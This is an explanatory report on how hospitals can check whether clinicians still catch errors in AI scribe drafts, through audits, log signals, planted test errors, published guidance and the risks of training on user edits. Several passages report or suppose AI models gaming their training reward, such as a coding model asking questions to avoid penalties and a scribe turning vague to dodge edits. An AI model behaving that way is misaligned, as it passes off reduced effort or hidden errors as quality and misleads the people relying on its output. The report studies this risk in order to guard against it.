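To run an audit, the hospital picks drafts at random. Auditors compare each draft with the recording or the chart, list its errors, and check whether each error is still in the signed version. Suppose they find 20 errors in 100 drafts, and clinicians had corrected 14 of them. The estimated detection rate is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The other six errors remained in the signed notes, which suggests a rate of about 60 errors per 1,000 signed notes.

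Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. A common way to calculate the uncertainty of a share from a small sample is the Wilson interval. If clinicians corrected k of the n errors that auditors found, its limits are

(k + z² ÷ 2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k × (n − k) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With k = 14 and n = 20, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

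Suppose the hospital repeats the audit after corrections have halved. If the drafts improved, auditors should find about 10 errors, seven corrected and three signed. If review weakened, they should find about 20, seven corrected and 13 signed. Even a fall from 14 corrected out of 20 to seven out of 20 would not be conclusive, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. An audit of this size can suggest that review has weakened, but the hospital would need a larger one to be confident.

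Auditors need roughly 80 errors to estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. At 0.2 errors per draft, they would have to check 400 drafts against their recordings, which would take about 67 hours if each draft took ten minutes. Better drafts require a larger audit. If the vendor halved the error rate, auditors would need 800 drafts to find 80 errors. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error. At that rate, auditors would have to check about 1,500 drafts to find 80 serious errors.

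Hospitals may also struggle to find willing auditors. Physicians at Davis took a median of only 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft, but Taylor and colleagues report that most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite repeated reminders.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling unedited notes more heavily, since every draft error in an unedited note is also a signed error. Suppose clinicians leave 150 of 1,000 notes unedited. Auditors read 50 of these and find 10 errors. They also read 85 of the 850 edited notes and find 17 errors, of which clinicians corrected 14. Each unedited note in the sample stands for three notes and each edited one for ten, so the estimates are

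draft errors = 10 × 3 + 17 × 10 = 200

corrected errors = 14 × 10 = 140

The detection rate is again 70%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 52% (14 out of 27), but only because the auditors chose so many unedited notes.

### When auditors disagree or miss errors

Auditors have to agree on what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors in decisions by clinical AI systems. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04, barely better than chance, on whether it was unacceptable.

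An audit's results depend as much on the instructions reviewers are given as on who the reviewers are. In their audit of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues had a language model review 1,295 suspected errors twice. When they told it to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to do so, it confirmed 9.3%. With a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0%. A hospital that used the lenient instruction in spring and the strict one in autumn would therefore find far fewer errors in autumn, even if its drafts were no better. Changing the model that does the auditing can have a similar effect. Auditors could check for this by reviewing some of the spring notes again in autumn to see whether they find the same errors.

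Auditors who miss errors don't necessarily bias the estimate of clinicians' detection rate. Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 errors, and clinicians correct 14 of them. If auditors notice half of the errors, and are equally likely to notice corrected and missed ones, they would find about 10, seven of them corrected. Their estimate of the detection rate would be correct, at 70%, but their estimate of the number of errors would be half the true figure.

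Errors that are hard for clinicians to notice are probably hard for auditors too. If the auditors find all 14 corrected errors but only three of the six left in the signed versions, the clinicians' detection rate appears to be 82% instead of 70%. Auditors can reduce this bias by listing a draft's errors before they see the signed version, because the clinician's edits would lead them to errors the clinician had already found.

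Language models could make large audits affordable, but they are poor at finding omissions. One reviewing prompt in Fox and colleagues' study of AI judges instructs the model to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript, so a model that follows it closely will not look for things the note leaves out. An audit by a language model could estimate how many false statements clinicians catch, but people would still have to check for omissions.

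### Signals in the software's logs

Hospitals will not audit hundreds of notes every week, so they also need signals that take less work to check and suggest when an audit is worthwhile. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams watch for clusters of overrides, changes in the time people spend on AI output, incident reports and software updates. They would review these weekly or monthly, and after an incident or an update.

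Taylor and colleagues advise hospitals to track both the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, to notice early if physicians become more or less vigilant. This is better than tracking only the average amount of editing, which can stay the same while both shares rise if some clinicians start signing drafts unread and others start rewriting them.

However, the unedited share, like the edit count, can't be used on its own to tell better drafts from weaker review. If errors are scattered across notes at random, the share of notes without a correction is about e^(−p × d), where e is roughly 2.718. In the example of 1,000 notes, this share rises from 87% to 93% whether the drafts improve or clinicians catch fewer errors.

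Edits that don't correct errors, such as style changes, can help distinguish the two, because a clinician who signs a draft unread makes no edits of any kind. If clinicians stopped reading half of their drafts, corrections would fall from 140 to 70 and other edits from 300 to 150. If the vendor halved the errors instead, corrections would also fall to about 70, but other edits would stay near 300. A fall in both kinds of edit is therefore a reason to audit, though it doesn't prove that review has weakened, since a vendor can also reduce style edits by adapting drafts to each clinician's preferences. Steady style edits don't prove careful reading either, because a clinician who skims can still fix the headings.

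Acceptance of message drafts gives some information about their errors, but it may miss subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* used an automated checker on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. But a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failures to escalate care, which were 1.1 percentage points more frequent. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages, but it is still a reason to count errors by type when acceptance rises.

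#### Time with the draft open

Review time is most informative when it is too short for the clinician to have read the draft. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read. A clinician who signs it ten seconds after opening it has hardly read it, unless they had already reviewed the draft in the vendor's app.

Longer review times don't prove careful review, because the draft may have been open while the clinician answered the phone. A gradual fall in review time is also ambiguous, since clinicians may be getting faster with practice or paying less attention as they get used to the drafts. A hospital would probably learn more from the share of notes that clinicians sign too quickly to have read than from the average review time.

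#### Changes by clinician

When a vendor improves a model, most clinicians who use it should make fewer corrections at about the same time. If only a few clinicians' edits fall, it is more likely that those clinicians have changed how they work.

Clinicians' editing habits differ so much that the hospital should compare each clinician with their own past edits, not with colleagues. It may also need to look at sections of the note separately. Cho and colleagues found that the number of lay terms clinicians removed varied far more in the history of the present illness, where the middle half of clinicians spanned a range of about 36 terms, than in the physical exam, where the range was about four. A new habit might therefore be easier to see in the exam section, although the number removed there may vary less simply because the section contains fewer lay terms.

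If a hospital with 400 scribe users flags every clinician whose edits show a drop so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, it will flag about 20 people even if nothing has changed. Others will be flagged because they moved to a different clinic or started describing their findings aloud. A flag is a reason to audit some of that clinician's notes, but a poor basis for discipline.

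#### Timing against software updates

If edits drop in the week of an update, the update probably caused the drop, because habituation usually takes longer. A hospital can only use this test if it knows when updates happen. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three AI scribes they audited, so they could only record the dates when they generated the notes.

Even a sudden drop doesn't prove the drafts are better. Biro and colleagues point out that an inaccurate note may result from the model, poor sound in the room, or a screen that makes review difficult. If an update changes both the model and the screen, clinicians may edit less because the new layout hides part of the draft. They may also review less carefully when the vendor announces that the new version is more accurate. If the vendor agrees to give the update to half the clinicians first, the hospital can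 at least compare their edits with those of colleagues who still have the old version.

Biro and colleagues also suggest running standardized test cases through the software. A hospital could keep recordings of 50 simulated visits and count the errors in the scribe's drafts after each update. Clinicians don't edit these drafts, so weaker review can't affect the result. If the scribe still makes 0.2 errors per test note but clinicians now make half as many corrections to real notes, weaker review becomes a much more likely explanation.

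But the test recordings never change, so they can't show whether real drafts have improved because clinicians speak more clearly. Biro and colleagues also concede that most US health care organizations may be unable to run their own tests and will have to rely on vendors or academic centres.

### Errors that surface after signing

A February 2026 editorial by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro started a debate about what happens after clinicians sign their notes, by asking whether researchers were measuring what matters. They accept that AI scribes save time but want to know whether patients fare better or worse than with other ways of taking notes. They cite a project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments would negatively affect clinical decisions. They also point out that exhausted clinicians make errors when they write notes themselves, and that scribes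 may prevent some of these.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, replied that researchers should follow errors beyond the signed note into referrals, orders, patient instructions and AI summaries. At each step, they would check whether the information was correct, whether anyone had fixed it, and whether it had affected care. For example, if a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. Unlike an error count, such studies would show which errors in signed notes matter.

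The comparison also needs a fair baseline. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* notes that clinicians were already copying wrong information from one note to the next before scribes arrived. The comparison should show whether scribes change the number of errors, where they occur and how easily people notice them. AI errors may be more uniform and less conspicuous than clinicians' own. A hospital that audits only AI-drafted notes can tell whether its detection rate is falling, but not whether its records are worse than before it adopted scribes.

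In Australia, the argument has become more urgent because clinicians upload notes to national records. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* reports the federal health department's concern that inaccurate scribe notes could damage the data in those records. The system relies on clinicians to check notes before uploading them. In the same publication, *The 10% nobody is counting* argues that even if clinicians spot nine in ten invented statements, nobody has tested the assumption that the one they miss is rare and mild. It also objects that most of clinicians' corrections are not logged. Irvine avoids this by storing both versions of each section.

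#### Later amendments

When a clinician amends a signed note, the hospital learns about an error that the original review missed. It can check the draft to see whether the scribe introduced the error. This evidence is more direct than a fall in edits, but there will be little of it. Suppose people eventually amend 5% of the errors in signed notes. In the example of 1,000 notes, the hospital would see one or two amendments if the drafts had improved and six or seven if review had weakened. Chance could easily hide that difference, and the amendments might arrive months later.

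Amendments also depend on who reads the notes. They may rise because a billing office has started to query missing details, or fall because clinicians have stopped reading one another's notes.

#### Patients' corrections

Patients can catch errors that a busy clinician overlooks, especially errors about their allergies, medications and family history. They also know whether anyone examined them. They are less able to judge whether the plan gives the right dose or the right reason for a test.

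Patients' corrections can rise because more patients are reading their notes, even if the notes haven't got worse. In a 2024 article for Medical Xpress, researchers suggested that patients who know about a scribe may be keener to see their records. A low count doesn't show that the notes are accurate, because many patients never open them, and those who don't read the hospital's language well are the least likely to report a mistake.

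### Planting test errors

A hospital could directly measure how well clinicians catch errors by putting known errors into drafts and recording the share they correct. Airports do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage. The software records the share that each security officer detects and gives the officer feedback. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening. The fake images also make threats appear more often, which should help officers stay alert.

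The method depends on realistic fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 images from a European airport, where officers had detected 88% of the planted threats. The raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). A planted error in a note could be just as artificial. Clinicians might easily spot a drug unrelated to the visit but still miss the plausible errors that a scribe makes.

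Quintarelli (2019), in *Reinforcing human centrality in AI through Prediction Poisoning*, proposed that diagnostic software sometimes give the doctor a deliberately wrong prediction. If the doctor disagrees with it, the doctor's diagnosis stands, but if the doctor agrees, the case goes to another person or system for another opinion. An AI scribe could remove any planted error the clinician missed and send the note back for a second review.

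This is much riskier than testing airport officers with false images, which leave the passenger's bag unchanged. A planted error would be in a real patient's note. The clinician might order a drug because of it before signing, or copy the draft into another system before the software could remove the error. The clinician might also remember the false detail later. Patients would face these risks without having agreed to them, and clinicians would spend part of their limited review time on errors the hospital had created.

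Hospitals can avoid most of these dangers by planting the errors in drafts of simulated visits. Clinicians will know they are being tested and will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on their everyday detection rate. A fall in the test result from 80% to 50% for the same clinicians would still be strong evidence that something has changed. Each clinician would need to see many errors, though, because 20 planted errors give an estimate no more precise than 20 errors in an audit.

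### What the guidance asks for

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations, released a framework for testing and monitoring scribes in July 2026. Suki and Nabla, which both sell scribes, were among the leaders of the work group (CHAI, 2026). CHAI's *Ambient AI* advises hospitals to keep measuring after launch, because checks before launch don't reliably predict how a scribe will behave in use.

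CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests measuring how often clinicians prefer AI summaries to those written by clinicians, but warns against using preference as a proxy for correctness, safety or benefit to patients. That warning, which is about structured side-by-side comparisons, should apply even more to acceptance rates, because a clinician who accepts a draft in a busy clinic usually has no second text to compare it with.

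For safety, CHAI wants hospitals to count errors directly. It says any error in a finalized note that could cause moderate or severe harm should trigger a safety review and a search for its cause. It also wants hospitals to aim for zero known clinically significant errors at sign-off. This target is easy to misread because it counts only known errors, so a hospital that audits ten notes a year is more likely to meet it than one that audits a thousand.

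CHAI also expects clinicians to review and sign every AI-drafted note, and suggests using audit logs to verify this. A hospital can confirm from a log that a clinician signed a note, but not that they read it. CHAI's measures don't include a detection rate, but a hospital could calculate one by applying CHAI's error counts to both the draft and the signed version of the same notes. CHAI also recommends recording which model version produced each note. The recommendation is meant for investigations and lawsuits, but a hospital could also use the record to compare edits before and after an update.

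Australia's guidance focuses more on the reviewer. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) links automation bias to the ongoing use of digital tools and tells clinicians to evaluate AI output critically every time. It adds that updates may not be obvious or announced by vendors. The Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on ambient scribes tells clinicians to review each summary for accuracy, ideally at the end of the visit, and to look for missing information as well as invented statements. They should also keep notes on the scribe's performance, discuss them with colleagues, and tell the hospital and the developer if the summaries get worse.

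Prompt review is sensible because the clinician still remembers the visit. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight and rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working. The Australian advice has this gap. Clinicians can report only the errors they notice, so reports, like edits, will fall whether drafts improve or review weakens. Slides published by the National Academies describe a monitoring platform, IMPACC, that would track automation bias and deskilling alongside how much clinicians use a tool. To measure either problem for a scribe, a hospital needs someone other than the signing clinician to check some of the notes.

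## What happens when low edit rates become a target or a training signal?

Clinicians normally edit a draft because they want the note to be different. A vendor, manager or clinician whose contract, bonus or appraisal depends on a low edit rate also has a reason to prevent edits, regardless of how good the drafts are. Goodhart's law describes the result, and *Measuring with quality* cites its common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

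*Building less-flawed metrics* separates two ideas behind the law. The social scientist Donald Campbell saw that people exploit a metric once others use it to judge them. A clinician judged on edit rates, for example, might leave a wrong phrase alone to protect a score. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that a pattern in past data can break down when the rules change. The general practitioners in the mock consultations had nothing to gain from editing less, so the close link between their editing time and errors may not hold in a clinic that rewards low edit rates.

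Health care has had this kind of problem before. The US agency that runs Medicare once used patients' pain scores to help set hospital payments. According to *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, the agency stopped because of growing concern that the scores encouraged doctors to over-prescribe opioids.

### Vendors, managers and clinicians

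The best evidence about vendors comes from software that writes code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub later realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version of the new training made suggestions too long and filled the code with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for comments.

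The coding company Cursor had a similar experience when it trained its Composer model on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

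A scribe vendor could cause the same problem unintentionally. A model trained to avoid edits might write "continue current medication", which contains no dose to correct, or leave out a symptom that was barely audible. It might also write more smoothly, which would make errors harder to notice. No published study appears to show a scribe becoming smoother or vaguer for this reason. Clinicians would also correct some of the vagueness, since they already replace words such as "antibiotics" with the name of the drug.

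The risk from managers is also supported only by argument. A manager could bring edits down by pressing for speed, for example by ranking clinics on how quickly they sign notes. The nearest documented parallel is a six-hour target for emergency departments in New Zealand. *Beyond Targets*, a comment on research into how hospitals gamed the target, notes that the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait. It adds that studies of such targets have found genuine improvements as well as harm. Pressure to reduce editing could also do some good if it led a hospital to demand shorter, better organized drafts.

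The simplest way for clinicians to improve a score based on edits is to stop editing. They could also reject a flawed section, if the hospital doesn't count unused sections in the edit rate, or correct the note in an addendum after signing it. Nobody seems to have studied clinicians who are scored this way. Rewarding clinicians for more edits, as proof of careful review, would work no better, because a clinician can change "right arm" to "R arm" without reading the rest of the note.

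*When Metrics Replace Values* recommends that health care metrics tied to payment be provisional, with regular reviews and an easy way to retire them. A hospital that writes an edit rate into a vendor's contract could give the clause an end date. It could also make payment depend on an audit showing that errors in signed drafts have not risen.

### DeepScore

DeepScribe, which sells an ambient scribe, has published a quality score that rewards low editing. *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024) describes how the company combined six measures into the score.

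| Component | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Items of medical information without a major or critical defect | 95.9% | 100 test notes |
| Items without a critical defect | 100.0% | 100 test notes |
| Key information captured | 90.2% | 100 test notes |
| Key information recorded accurately | 96.2% | 100 test notes |
| Minimally edited notes | 95.0% | 135,900 notes in routine use |
| Medical words transcribed correctly | 95.3% | 10 test notes |

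The DeepScore is the plain average of the six, 95.4%. DeepScribe classed the minimally edited rate as "User Acceptance".

A note counts as minimally edited if the clinician substituted fewer than 10% of its words. Additions and deletions don't count. In a 300-word note, a clinician could correct every drug dose, delete an invented physical examination and add three missing symptoms, and the note could still count as minimally edited. Oleson reasons that clinicians often add information from outside the visit and delete relevant text for unknown reasons. That is a fair reason not to count those edits, but ignoring them also hides most corrections of omissions. In the Melbourne emergency department, doctors added about eight times as many words as they deleted, and most of the additions had a basis in the transcript.

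The composite DeepScore can also stay the same while drafts get worse. If clinicians stopped reading their drafts and the minimally edited rate rose five points to 100%, the rise would offset a five-point fall in the share of key information captured. The DeepScore would still be 95.4% if its other components did not change.

In DeepScribe's favour, the other five components don't depend on how clinicians edit. Four come from auditors who compared the scribe's notes with notes by expert human scribes, and the fifth comes from a check of the transcription. Oleson also acknowledges that edits may reflect personal preference, that equal weights are a subjective choice, and that the score has had little validation, but he doesn't list clinicians who sign without reading as a limitation. DeepScribe treats low editing as a sign of quality, but nothing suggests that it wrote its notes to avoid edits.

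### The case for learning from edits

Vendors can also use edits to train the model that writes the drafts. Developers usually pay people to write good answers or to choose between two answers, whereas edits cost nothing extra and come from people who care how the text turns out. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use them. A developer can train the model to write the edited version, to prefer the edited version to the draft, or to reduce the amount of editing, which makes low editing the explicit target.

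Edits are especially useful for learning how someone likes to write. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a system that does this without retraining the model. After a substantial edit, CIPHER has a language model describe a preference that would explain it, such as a taste for bullet points, and stores the description. When the user brings a similar document, CIPHER adds the most relevant descriptions to the model's instructions.

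Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. GPT-4 acted as the user in these tests, following preferences that Gao and colleagues had written. Real people may be less consistent. In a small comparison judged by seven people, CIPHER's summaries were rated better than those of the best competing method in 11 of 15 pairs.

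A scribe with such a system could save clinicians from making the same style changes in every note. Clinicians could read the stored preferences and fix any that were wrong. With fewer style edits, corrections of errors would make up a larger share of the edit rate. However, CIPHER treats a barely edited draft as confirmation that it inferred the right preference. This is sensible if the user has read the draft, but a clinician who signs drafts unread would confirm whatever preferences the scribe had inferred.

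### Training on facts the model never had

Factual edits are riskier to learn from than style edits. Suppose a clinician adds a potassium result that arrived after the AI scribe wrote its draft. A model trained on the edited note learns to write a potassium result when its input contains none, and it may invent one for a later patient.

Jeong and colleagues, of Abridge, Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University, estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. They studied the assessment and plan from 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties. Software flagged 57% of the notes, and a team member who reviewed 20 encounters confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. With only 20 checked, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, or higher if the software missed some ungrounded edits.

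Jeong and colleagues used their labels for each edit (clinical or non-clinical, grounded or ungrounded, and general or personal) to decide which edits a model should learn from.

Real edited notes are rarely public, so they tested the method on semi-synthetic data. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary that the patient's own clinician had written. The added facts therefore came from a clinician's summary, but the editing was much heavier than in most clinics. One model's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas the sections that clinicians edited at Irvine grew from 205 to 210.

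When Jeong and colleagues trained the models on the raw edits, their summaries covered more of what clinicians had written but were less faithful to the patients' records. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the base model's summaries, produced without this training, better grounded in eight.

Before training, the filter undoes ungrounded edits by removing text the editor added, restoring text the editor deleted, and reversing replacements. Models trained on the filtered versions wrote summaries that were at least as well grounded as the base model's in nine of the ten admissions. The results were more mixed when the filter also undid personal edits, with five summaries better grounded and four worse.

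Automatic scores for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, show how much the filter recovered. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the summary's clinical terms match those in the clinician's summary.

| Training | Statements supported by the record | Match with clinician's terms |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 90.0% | 0.25 |
| All edits | 75.3% | 0.38 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 81.1% | 0.37 |
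| All identified ungrounded edits undone | 88.0% | 0.37 |

The filter prevented most of the harm and kept nearly all of the benefit. But the filtered summaries averaged 220 words, compared with 109 from the base model. If statements are about equally long, each filtered summary contained more than twice as many unsupported statements as one from the base model, and a clinician would have to find them. The result also depends on the software that sorts the edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them instead of GPT-5.5, the share of supported statements recovered only to 83.5%.

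Undoing an edit can also put an error back. If a patient says she has stopped taking a drug and the clinician deletes it from the draft, the filter may restore the drug because the chart still lists it. The restored text matches the model's input but is wrong about the patient.

### When missed errors count as approved text

Filtering out ungrounded edits doesn't help with errors that clinicians fail to correct. Jeong and colleagues instructed their simulated editor to fix every detail that conflicted with the clinician's summary and add every missing one, but real reviewers miss many errors. A model trained on signed notes would learn those errors as clinician-approved text.

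Misra and colleagues tested incomplete editing with simulated users who acted on only some of their preferences. Before training, the model's summaries needed about 0.95 word edits per word of the draft. Training on thorough edits reduced this to 0.54, but training on partial edits left it at 0.93. With partial edits, teaching the model to prefer the edited version to the draft reduced the figure to 0.83, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.36. The preference method requires only that the edited version be better than the draft, even if it is still not good.

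These partial editors chose at random which preferences to act on, so each fault was corrected in some of the examples. But an error that clinicians never notice appears in both the draft and the signed note. Preference training then does little to remove the error, and training on the signed note reinforces it.

For any one kind of error, the loop can be written as

errors in the next drafts = a × errors in the current drafts × (1 − detection rate)

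where a is the factor by which retraining multiplies the errors left in the signed notes. If the new model makes each error as often as it occurs in those notes, a is 1, and any error that clinicians sometimes catch becomes rarer. This is a strong argument for learning from edits. Misra and colleagues prove a related result: repeated editing moves text towards an ideal, provided users always have some chance of producing that ideal. But they define the ideal mainly by how little users would edit it, and text that nobody edits can still be wrong.

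Suppose a clinic's drafts contain 100 obvious errors, of which clinicians catch 90%, and 100 plausible ones, of which they catch 10%. They correct 100 errors and leave the other 100 in the signed notes. If the vendor retrains the model on those notes and a is 1, the next drafts contain 10 obvious errors and 90 plausible ones. Clinicians who read as carefully as before correct 18 of these and miss 82. Corrections have fallen by 82%, but errors in the signed notes have fallen by only 18%. The share of errors that clinicians catch has dropped from 50% to 18% because most of the remaining errors are hard to notice.

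Plausible errors would increase if a were above about 1.11, because clinicians remove only a tenth of them. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data influenced by its own past outputs can make it more useful but also amplify its biases. This retraining was often more stable when models reproduced the variety in their data. A scribe that always wrote the most likely sentence would lose that variety. If 80% of notes about coughs say that the lungs are clear, it might write this in all of them, even when nobody listened to the patient's chest.

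There is no published evidence of this loop in a deployed scribe. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely to be caught when models are trained on live use, because real users are trying to get things done and each failure works like a bug report. This argument is more convincing for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong. A false statement that a patient's lungs are clear may cause no trouble for months, and by then the vendor may have retrained the model several times.

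Vendors could weaken the loop by training on notes that auditors have corrected against the recording. Audits cover few notes, but they correct errors that clinicians miss. Vendors would have to set aside some audited notes for testing, because a model tested on notes it was trained on would look more accurate than it is.
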